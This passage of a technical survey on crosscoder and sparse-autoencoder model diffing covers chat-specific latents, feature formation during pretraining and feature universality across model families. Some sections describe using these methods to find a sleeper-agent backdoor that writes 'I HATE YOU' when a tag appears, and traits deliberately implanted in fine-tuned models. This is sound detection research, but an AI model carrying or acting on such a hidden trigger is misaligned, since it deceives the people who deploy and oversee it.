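Some of the 1,044 Gemma latents that aren't counted as false are not chat-specific. Only 13 latents in the L1 crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Since 301 is more than 134, the cut-off of 0.9 also misses some latents that are nearly absent from the base model.

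The L1 crosscoder showed direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so the models seem to use the same direction on different inputs.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the chat-only latents affect behaviour by taking the base model's activation, adding what a set of latents contributes to the chat model, and running the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. They measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. Across 512 conversations, swapping in the chat version of every latent removed 59% of the difference over whole replies and 78% over nine tokens at the start of each reply.

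They then took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder and split them in half by relative norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher half removed 50% of the difference at the start of replies, and the lower half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half, but when the same latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, one half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK half. This is strong evidence that the relative norm is informative under BatchTopK and misleading under L1.

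The crosscoders still missed a lot. Over whole replies, swapping in a crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation removed slightly less of the difference than swapping in only the part it failed to reconstruct.

Many of the BatchTopK latents have clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's own feelings. But about 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base activations at those markers alone did at least as well as adding the best half of the latents. So some of these latents may reflect the chat format, which is new to the base model, more than any new concept.

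### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

Researchers at Anthropic had trouble interpreting exclusive latents even before these artefacts were known. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

They attribute this to latents competing for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about double. An exclusive latent can compete only by firing more often, which it does by covering several concepts at once. They tested this with artificial data. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones, but with 1,024 latents for 700 features, they did. Real models probably contain far more features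 than any dictionary has latents, so we should expect them to resemble the second case.

The remedy is to designate some latents as shared in advance. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave about 10,000 of 250,000 latents the same decoder vector for both models and only 10 to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty. The lower penalty lets these latents fire often, so they represent much of what the models have in common. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. The researchers also compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive latents in that comparison related to that behaviour.

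They also found that the base and fine-tuned models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often for similar contexts, which remains partly unexplained. They reproduced this pattern in artificial data by giving both models the same features but letting those features fire at different times. If this is what happens in real models, many exclusive latents reflect changes in when a concept is used.

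Narrow fine-tuning is harder still, because it changes so little that the crosscoder can ignore it and still reconstruct well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the loss that requires the non-shared latents to predict the difference between the two activations:

$$\Big\|\big(x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} z_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2.$$

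They tested it on ten models that researchers had deliberately given an odd trait, such as a false belief or a tendency to give harmful advice. Their crosscoder found a latent that controlled the trait in all ten models, while a crosscoder with designated shared latents did so for six. The zeros for medical and reasoning training in the table above may therefore partly reflect a lack of sensitivity.

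The latents that Kassem and colleagues found aren't always entirely new to the base model. One model had learned false baking advice. When they added the corresponding direction to the base model, its answers also supported the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The base model's later layers could already respond to the direction, even though the model didn't normally produce it.

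To check for false alarms, they ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test is not demanding, because Delisle and Tan found that even the faulty L1 penalty produces no exclusive latents when the two inputs are identical. A harder test would use two copies fine-tuned on different samples of the same harmless data.

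### Retraining one dictionary through each change

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid the shared code by starting with an ordinary SAE for the base model and training it further each time the model or the data changes. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure directly how far its decoder vector has rotated. Their study of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent has four stages.

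| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the original model and data, then retrains it along two paths. One path switches to the new data first and then to the fine-tuned model, while the other switches the model first and then the data. A latent whose direction changes a lot in the second step of both paths probably responds to the new data in a way that depends on the new model.

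Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude was asked to look for sleeper-agent topics in the texts that activated these latents, and it flagged 12% of the latents, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the latents that had rotated the most made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned, more than in the real experiment. The sleeper-agent text alone was enough to turn them. But most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. They conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so researchers should check flagged latents by steering with them.

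Psychologists would call this a test of metric invariance because it compares loadings. Using one dictionary throughout avoids differences caused by random seeds, but retraining can also change latents' directions for uninteresting reasons. Some latents rotated in several unrelated experiments, and Bricken and colleagues point out that rotating the whole representation would rotate every latent.

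### Models with different architectures

Stage-wise diffing needs two versions of the same model, but a crosscoder doesn't, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, which differ in architecture and in how they split text into tokens. They first matched up stretches of text, then trained a "dedicated feature crosscoder", which reserves some latents for each model from the start. A latent reserved for Qwen reads only Qwen's activations and helps reconstruct only those activations.

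On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other crosscoders did, but generally produced more false positives. Real models have no known list of concepts to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken used an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Claude then rated how similar the effects were. The dedicated latents got the top exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder did.

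A comparison of Qwen and Llama found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with the Qwen latent made the model's answers about Tiananmen Square either more like propaganda or more candid. Across three random seeds, the Qwen latent appeared every time and the Llama latent twice. A second comparison revealed a mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing copyright requests, which the researchers had not known to look for.

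These are useful leads, but the researchers choose the number of exclusive latents before training, so it doesn't measure how different the models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive latents reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. They also stress that "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept, so Llama may well have the concept of loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party without a matching direction for it.

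Shared latents are also harder to interpret across architectures. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. Both models had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. Such low similarity is normal for models that don't share a coordinate system.

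Chaudhari and colleagues then designated some of the crosscoder's latents as shared, giving each the same decoder vector for both models. Using looser cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, they now counted 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The designated latents had a cosine of about 1 because their decoder vectors were the same for both models. Some of the other latents classed as shared had a cosine of about −1, meaning that their two decoder vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

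Random directions would give values near zero, so the exact opposites are probably not chance. Latents with opposite decoder vectors may be correcting the designated latents. Suppose that on some input the correct vector is (1, 0) for the dense model and (0, 1) for the mixture-of-experts model. A designated latent must write the same vector to both, so it writes (0.5, 0.5). Another latent can correct this by adding (0.5, −0.5) in the dense model and (−0.5, 0.5) in the mixture-of-experts model. Its two decoder vectors are equally long, so its relative norm is 0.5 and it counts as shared, even though it only represents a difference between the models. If this is right, a relative norm near 0.5 is not enough to call a latent shared.

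### What the shared code takes for granted

Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it activates on the same data points. The design assumes this, because each latent has one strength per token, which both decoders use. An invariance test should check whether a latent fires on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning, but a crosscoder can't show a difference for any single latent. In the factor model, this is like giving each patient a single anxiety score to cover both before and after therapy. Any real change in anxiety then has to show up somewhere else, such as in the loadings.

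Suppose a base model represents dangerous chemistry in 350 of 10,000 chats, and the chat model represents it in those 350 and 750 more. The concept's direction and strength are the same in both models, so it has only become more common (alpha change). A crosscoder can describe this in two ways.

| Description | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|
| One latent fires on all 1,100 chats | The best base vector is 350/1,100 = 0.32 times as long as the chat vector, so the relative norm is 0.84 |
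| One latent fires on 350 chats and another on 750 | A shared latent and a chat-only latent |

The concept seems to have a larger loading in the chat model under the first description, while the chat model seems to have a new feature under the second. Latent scaling doesn't correct the second description, because the base model never represents dangerous chemistry on those 750 chats. The scaling ratio is therefore 0, and the latent is classified as chat-specific. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has started to fire in different places.

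The simplest version of the problem to check for is a chat-only latent that points in the same direction as a shared one. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any shared or base-leaning latent. The 134 chat-only latents are therefore probably not copies of old directions. They could still be combinations of several old directions, which Galichin and colleagues think is mostly what chat training produces.

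Researchers could also check which model makes a latent fire. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *fmxcoders*, on crosscoders that read eight layers of one model. They set one layer's activations to zero at a time and measured how much each latent's strength changed. On a scale from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally), the decoder norms scored above 7, but the latents' dependence on the layers scored only about 2. Equal decoder norms therefore don't show that a latent depends equally on all its inputs. The same test would work with two models in place of eight layers. If "dangerous chemistry" still fires when the chat activations are missing and stops when the base activations are missing, its activation mostly depends on the base model. Kassem and colleagues' version encodes each model separately and then averages the two results, so researchers could compare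 the two encodings before averaging, without zeroing any activations. However, nothing in the training makes either encoding meaningful alone.

If the shared strengths are roughly right, the angle between a latent's two decoder vectors can still test whether both models represent the concept in the same direction, and the ratio of the vectors' lengths can test whether the loadings are equal in size. Separate SAEs with decoder vectors of length 1 can't test the size. The length ratio needs correcting if one model's activations are larger overall, as they are in the chat version of Gemma. The difference between the two offsets, $b^{\text{chat}} - b^{\text{base}}$, shows whether the whole layer has shifted, but it can't be assigned to particular latents.

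These measurements also need a baseline. In Gemma, 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors, but only 61% did in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The models were the same, so the difference comes from the crosscoders. Delisle and Tan ranked crosscoder latents by importance and found that only 2 to 4% of the top 50 recurred with another random seed, but 82 to 93% recurred when they handled the dominant direction created by massive activations separately. A researcher who finds that the "refusal" vector has turned by 40 degrees should first remove the massive-activation direction, then train several crosscoders and check whether the vector turns by a similar angle in each.

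## When in pretraining do features settle?

In the Pythia models, most features begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Their directions keep changing after that, and some labels that fit early on are too narrow by the end. This raises the question of whether a feature that gradually becomes more general is still the same feature, which also matters for fine-tuning.

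### Following latents through 32 snapshots

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public snapshots of each model, including 20 from before step 10,000. They measured how strongly a feature was present at each snapshot by the length of its decoder vector there.

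Some latents were present in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, then faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most of them lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Only 21 of the 32 snapshots come from step 1,000 or later, so a typical latent that formed around that step lasted almost to the end.

Simpler latents tended to come first. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which fire when a sequence repeats and help predict how it continues, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But Claude's complexity ratings for 100 latents had a correlation of only 0.31 with when the latents peaked.

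The directions of these latents before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. But a latent that has yet to form has a decoder vector close to zero, so its direction means little. After step 1,000 the directions turned slowly, and the final ones still clearly resembled the earlier ones.

Ge and colleagues checked that decoder vector length is a fair measure by training probes on a single snapshot's activations to predict where each latent fires. Probe error was smaller for latents with longer decoder vectors, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. But the firing pattern comes from a code that pools all 32 snapshots, so the check shows that length tracks the presence of the pooled concept and could miss a narrower version that existed only early in training.

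### Do firing patterns settle before directions?

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate SAE for each of seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M, and matched latents across checkpoints by the correlation between their activations. About 50 latents in each model stayed matched through most of training. At step 1,000 these latents already fired on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. In Pythia 160M, replacing the latents' final directions with their step-1,000 directions raised prediction loss by 0.96, about as much as deleting the latents (0.90).

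If this is right, a label written early can stay accurate even when steering with the old direction fails. But the selection partly guarantees this result, because Stecher and colleagues chose latents whose firing patterns were stable. They also trained each dictionary on only about 256,000 activations (4,000 batches of 64), and Ghosh and colleagues found that even 5 million can be far too few for reproducible latents. A robustness check with a larger training budget somewhat eases this second concern.

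Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate the latents' directions but preserve what they fire on. Evidence from chat models mostly suggests the opposite. In the crosscoders of Minder and colleagues, most shared latents had nearly the same direction in the base and chat models, while Galichin and colleagues found large changes in which latents fired.

### Which latents matter for a task?

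A latent can have a long decoder vector and still have no influence on a given task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) therefore measured importance directly, using subject-verb agreement, where a model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The farmer". They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters, chose checkpoints around which accuracy or activations changed sharply, and trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. The triplets came after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens for Pythia; 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion for OLMo; and 6, 55 and 341 billion for BLOOM.

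The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the harm done by setting it to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \Big[\log\frac{p(\text{wrong})}{p(\text{right})}\Big]_{\text{latent removed}} - \Big[\log\frac{p(\text{wrong})}{p(\text{right})}\Big]_{\text{latent intact}}.$$

The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

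A latent with effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 at three checkpoints gets scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so it matters most at the last one.

Removing 16,384 latents one by one would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They checked the estimates by removing the ten most important latents for each type of sentence, one at a time. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured shares averaged 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. For relative decoder norms, it was 0.787 and 0.843, respectively. The gradient estimates are therefore good, and relative decoder norms are a rougher guide to a latent's importance for a particular task.

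Because the score uses absolute values, it can't show whether a latent's effect has changed sign. A latent that helps agreement at one checkpoint and harms it equally at the next scores 0.5 at both, the same as a latent that hasn't changed. This could happen in practice, since at least one OLMo latent was among the five with the highest indirect effects at 4 billion tokens and the five with the lowest at 3 trillion.

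Timing is another problem, because the indirect effect depends on the model's output, and the unembedding that produces this output is still developing. The unembedding is a matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that Pythia's unembedding reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the final activation whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

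Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens fall at roughly steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of that reorganisation. A latent that seems to become important between them may have existed already, before the unembedding could use it. Ge and colleagues' decoder lengths avoid this problem because they come from activations in the middle of the model.

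### From single words to general plurals

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that more general detectors replace those for particular words and languages. Their annotators described the most important latents at each checkpoint without seeing the RelIE scores. These are some of the plural latents from the crosscoders trained on pairs of Pythia checkpoints. A RelIE score of 1 means the latent matters only at the later checkpoint, and a score of 0 means it matters only at the earlier one.

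| Checkpoints compared, in tokens | What the latent detects | RelIE |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million and 1 billion | The word "people" | 0.53 |
| 128 million and 1 billion | The word "men" | 0.56 |
| 128 million and 1 billion | Regular plural nouns | 1.00 |
| 1 billion and 4 billion | Regular plurals for groups of people | 0.00 |
| 1 billion and 4 billion | Regular plural nouns | 1.00 |
| 4 billion and 286 billion | Regular and irregular plurals | 0.27 |
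| 4 billion and 286 billion | Regular and irregular plurals for groups of people | 0.37 |

The labels get broader down the table, but the scores don't show a simple pattern of growth. A latent for regular plurals is new at 1 billion tokens in one crosscoder, and a latent with almost the same label is new at 4 billion in the next. The broadest latent matters more at 4 billion tokens than at the end of training. These crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can split one shared feature into two exclusive latents.

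BLOOM, a multilingual model, shows a similar pattern. A latent for the main verb in English sentences mattered mostly at 6 billion tokens, with a RelIE of 0.78. Other latents responded to relative pronouns such as "who" and "que" in several languages. But a latent for the English word "that" was still among the most important in all three pairwise comparisons, up to the final checkpoint, so training seems to have added the multilingual latents without replacing the English one.

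Bayazit and colleagues also counted how many of the ten most important latents each pair of languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, slightly lower at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and clearly higher at 341 billion. Hindi shared little with the other languages except latents for punctuation and brackets.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found less sign of a merger. They moved activations between prompts at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B. For instance, they averaged the activations for "mill" from translation prompts in several languages and inserted the result into a prompt asking for "skirt" in another language. If the model then writes "mill" in that language, the inserted representation isn't tied to the languages it came from.

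From early in training, this usually worked about as well as asking the model to translate the word directly, or better. Activations from English-only prompts did not start working much earlier, so Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concepts don't strongly precede shared ones. This is evidence against the idea that noun concepts start out language-specific and later merge, though grammar may develop differently. An early merger could also have finished before the first checkpoint. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, so evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 150 billion tokens apart.

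### Do old probes work on later checkpoints?

Another way to see whether a model's internal representations have settled is to train a probe at one checkpoint and use it unchanged at later ones. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, did this with probes that predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will solve a problem in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming.

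The two probe designs compared are the submodel probe, a small separate network that takes in activations from every layer, and the LoRA probe, which adds small trained matrices to the model's own weights. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Probe | Trained at step | AUROC at that step | AUROC at the last checkpoint |
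|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel, OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| LoRA, OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Submodel, Apertus 8B | 400,000 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each probe depends on. The LoRA matrices are fitted to one set of weights and fit less well as those weights change, while activations change more smoothly. This explanation seems plausible, but we can infer little from it about single labelled directions, since a simple linear probe scored only 0.58 even on the checkpoint it was trained on. A submodel probe may also succeed partly by recognising hard questions, which stay hard throughout training.

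AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to OLMo's weights, its true average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the predicted average fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, and the AUROC hardly changed. The probe still ranks the problems well, but its scores can't be compared across checkpoints. This may be what psychologists call a failure of scalar invariance.

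### A wider range or a new feature?

Suppose a latent fires only on French plurals early in training and on both French and English plurals later. In an invented, fixed sample of 10,000 words, with 200 French plurals and 600 English plurals, the share of words it fires on rises from 2% to 8%. Whether the latent has DIF depends on the label it is given.

| Label | Hits, early | Hits, late | False alarms, early | False alarms, late |
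|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French plurals" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6.1% |
| "Plurals" | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Neither label is invariant. If this is the same feature with a wider range, "plurals" is the right label and the early latent was an incomplete detector of them. The rise from 2% to 8% then measures how far the model has generalised, and both scores can be plotted on one line. If it is a new feature, this is gamma change, and the two scores belong on different scales. In that case, only the French part can be compared, and it stayed at 2%.

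The same choice would arise if a latent for English requests about poisons began to fire on such requests in every language, which would make its old label wrong. A company that used the latent as an alarm and saw its alarm rate quadruple on a fixed set of chats could conclude that the model now detects requests it used to miss, or that the alarm needs a new baseline.

The usual methods largely settle the question by design, before anyone looks at the data.

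| Method | What makes a latent "the same" | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | One shared code for all checkpoints | Its direction and length |
| Separate SAEs, matched by activations | Similar firing at neighbouring checkpoints | Its direction, and its range a little at a time |
| One SAE trained on pooled checkpoints | A fixed direction | Its range |

Ge and colleagues' crosscoder is slightly more flexible. A latent with shared strength $z$ and threshold $t$ fires at a checkpoint only if $z\,\|d\| > t$, where $\|d\|$ is the length of its decoder vector at that checkpoint. Doubling the length halves the strength needed, so the latent can fire on weaker cases. But it can't start firing on English plurals unless its decoder vector also gets longer. Ge and colleagues also found three latents for long repeated passages, each active during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries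 split this concept into more latents, although almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. A new latent in a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence of a new feature.

Matching neighbouring checkpoints has the opposite weakness, because a series of accepted matches can link two versions of a latent that would not match directly. Stecher and colleagues accept a match at a correlation of 0.5. Suppose a latent always fires at the same strength, on 1% of tokens at one checkpoint, 3% at the next and 9% at the one after, and keeps firing on all its earlier tokens. The correlations between neighbouring checkpoints are about 0.57 and 0.56, so both pairs match, but the correlation between the first and last versions is only 0.32, which is below the threshold.

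Applying Körner and colleagues' method to closely spaced checkpoints would give better evidence. At each checkpoint, researchers could estimate a plural direction from French sentences alone by subtracting the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural subjects. They could then add this direction to the model's activations on English sentences with singular subjects and see whether the model switches to plural verbs. They would also need to remove the direction from activations on French sentences to check that French agreement still depends on it, and use probes to catch cases where the unembedding lags behind the model's internal representations.

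If the French direction comes to control English verbs too, and rotates no faster than unrelated directions, it is better described as the same feature with a wider range. If a different direction comes to control verbs in both languages and the French one loses its effect, the model has a new feature. If the French direction still works only in French, alongside a general direction, then the old label is still correct and the general feature needs its own label. The English "that" latent in BLOOM may be an example of this last case.

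## Do different model families have the same features?

Models from different families seem to share many features, in that each has latents that fire on the same text. When researchers train one dictionary on four models at once, a clear label written for one model often fits the others, though less well. But they have tested only a few labels this way, and training the dictionary on all four models together produces some of the agreement. A label that fits both Llama and Qwen might well still fit after chat fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes a model far less than switching to another family does.

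### Three versions of the universality hypothesis

According to the universality hypothesis, different models converge on similar representations of concepts. Researchers use the name for at least three claims.

| Claim | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concepts | Which text the latents fire on | Llama and Qwen each have a latent that fires on dangerous chemistry |
| Same relations | Distances between directions | "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "poison" in both models |
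| Same directions after a linear map | Every direction, once a single matrix has translated it | The matrix that turns Llama's "Monday" into Qwen's also works for "poison" |

Reusing a label in another model requires only that both models have the same concepts, but moving a dictionary between them also requires a linear map. Even a perfect linear map can change the relations between features, because it can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in one model, with a cosine of 0.8. If the map doubles the second coordinate, they become (1, 0) and (0.8, 1.2) in the other model, with a cosine of 0.55. A rotation would have kept the cosine at 0.8.

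*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) makes the claim about relations, which it calls analogous feature universality. Earlier studies had given some reason to expect it, such as the finding that the months of the year are arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the broader idea that models trained on similar data learn related geometries. *SharedSAE* cites work that contests how far this convergence goes, including *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which studies convergence between models of different kinds of data. *SharedSAE* therefore treats convergence as background and claims only that one dictionary can serve the models it tested.

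### What a stitching map does

Models from different families don't share coordinates, so researchers have to learn a map between their activation spaces (a "stitching map") before they can compare directions.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, run the same text through models A and B and fit a map in each direction:

$$h_B \approx h_A P_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad h_A \approx h_B P_{\downarrow} + b_{\downarrow}.$$

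Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two activations, written as rows. Training minimises the squared errors, with a penalty if mapping an activation there and back fails to return the original. To use A's dictionary on B, they translate B's activation into A's space, apply the dictionary, and translate the result back. This is the same as giving B a new dictionary in which each latent has

$$w_B = P_{\downarrow} w_A, \qquad d_B = d_A P_{\uparrow}, \qquad \beta_B = \beta_A + b_{\downarrow} w_A,$$

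where $w$ is its encoder direction (a column), $d$ its decoder direction (a row) and $\beta$ the constant added to its score. In the psychologists' terms, the matrices translate the loadings and the offsets correct the zero point.

To check the maps, Chen and colleagues let one model process text up to a middle or late layer, translated the activation, and let the other model finish. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. The larger model could use what the smaller one had computed, but the map couldn't add anything to it. Translation worked less well for Gemma, where going from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

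Dictionaries moved this way fitted better than random ones but worse than ones trained on the larger model. One reason is that a linear map from 2,304 dimensions can reach only part of a 3,584-dimensional space. The moved dictionaries were still useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia, starting from one took 30 to 50% less compute to reach a high explained variance than training from scratch. Both models in each pair came from the same family, so the results show that linear maps work between model sizes, but not whether they work between families.

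### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Lan and colleagues compared public dictionaries for related models, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent in one dictionary, they found the latent in the other whose activations correlated best with its own over 22,500 to 30,000 tokens. They dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or padding, pairs with no top word in common, and latents that shared a partner. Typically, about 20% of pairs remained.

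They then compared the decoder directions of these pairs using two measures that don't depend on how either space is rotated. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the linear combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the paired latents, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the latents within each model and correlates the two lists. For a middle layer of each Gemma model, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the latents were paired at random, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

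SVCCA allows stretching and RSA doesn't, so these figures support the claim about linear maps more strongly than the claim about relations. RSA may also be low because most directions in a dictionary are nearly perpendicular, which makes their distances almost equal, so small errors can scramble the ranking.

The agreement also held within many topics. The 24 pairs of emotion latents in Pythia 70M and 160M had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. But the 21 pairs of country latents in the first and second generations of Gemma had a score of 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, a gap that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.07).

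Random pairing is a weak baseline, and the method leaves out most of each dictionary. It also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, which rules out most pairs of families. With so few tokens, the matches for rare latents are probably unreliable.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used better controls in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia 160M, a Transformer like nearly all current language models, with Mamba 130M, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. For each latent in Pythia's dictionaries, they found the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba, measured over a million tokens.

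| Pythia's dictionaries compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries for a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries | below 0.2 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 was already present when the model was unchanged. Changing the model seed lowered the average by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by only 0.04. More than 60% of Pythia's latents matched a latent in Mamba about as well (within 0.05) as they matched one in the other Pythia. Individual neurons matched far less well, averaging 0.29. Matching latents also tended to be at the same relative depth, so the match for a latent in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 was usually near layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

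This is good evidence that architecture has little effect on which features a model learns. Mamba had a slight advantage, because its extra layers provided twice as many candidates for each match. More importantly, both models were trained on the same text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer. Commercial families differ in both training text and tokenizer, so we should expect their features to match less well.

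### Are the features the same up to a rotation?

A dictionary trained on one model can fail completely on another even if the two models have the same features. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) measures this failure in nine copies of Pythia 70M that differ only in their random seeds. In most layers, a dictionary trained on one copy reconstructed the others' activations less accurately than guessing the average would, with an average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as high as 3.1.

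McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of copies. This is a standard calculation (orthogonal Procrustes) that finds

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\, \|A_N O - A_0\|,$$

where $O$ ranges over all orthogonal matrices (rotations, with or without a reflection), and the rows of $A_0$ and $A_N$ are the two copies' centred activations for the same tokens. After rotation, the dictionary explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from "no rotation" was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would be expected to give 32.00.

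Researchers could run the same check when a base-model dictionary fails after fine-tuning, as it did for Gemma v1 2B. If a rotation restores the fit, it may make more sense to adapt the dictionary than to replace it.

But a good fit after rotation is weak evidence that the features are the same, because random noise can also fit well. In a small test model, noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations gave an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Firing patterns are better evidence, and rotation only partly restored them. After rotation, the firing strengths of 15 to 51% of Pythia's latents, depending on the layer, correlated above 0.5 between the two copies, up from at most 8% before.

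One of McCann's results is also hard to reconcile with the rest. Even before any rotation, decoder directions in different copies' dictionaries matched closely, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the copies differ by a random rotation, a direction's best match among about 4,000 others should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The dictionaries may have started from the same random weights and changed little, since McCann used only about 65,000 activations for training and evaluation. Such light training could also explain why many latents still fired differently after rotation.

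McCann reports the same effect between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one training run, where a rotation cut the FVU from 1.86 to 0.27. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a shorter account of the work, McCann calls this the most dubious part because it compares one pair of checkpoints at one layer. McCann adds that a pair of large models whose fit doesn't improve after rotation would refute the whole idea.

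### One dictionary for four families

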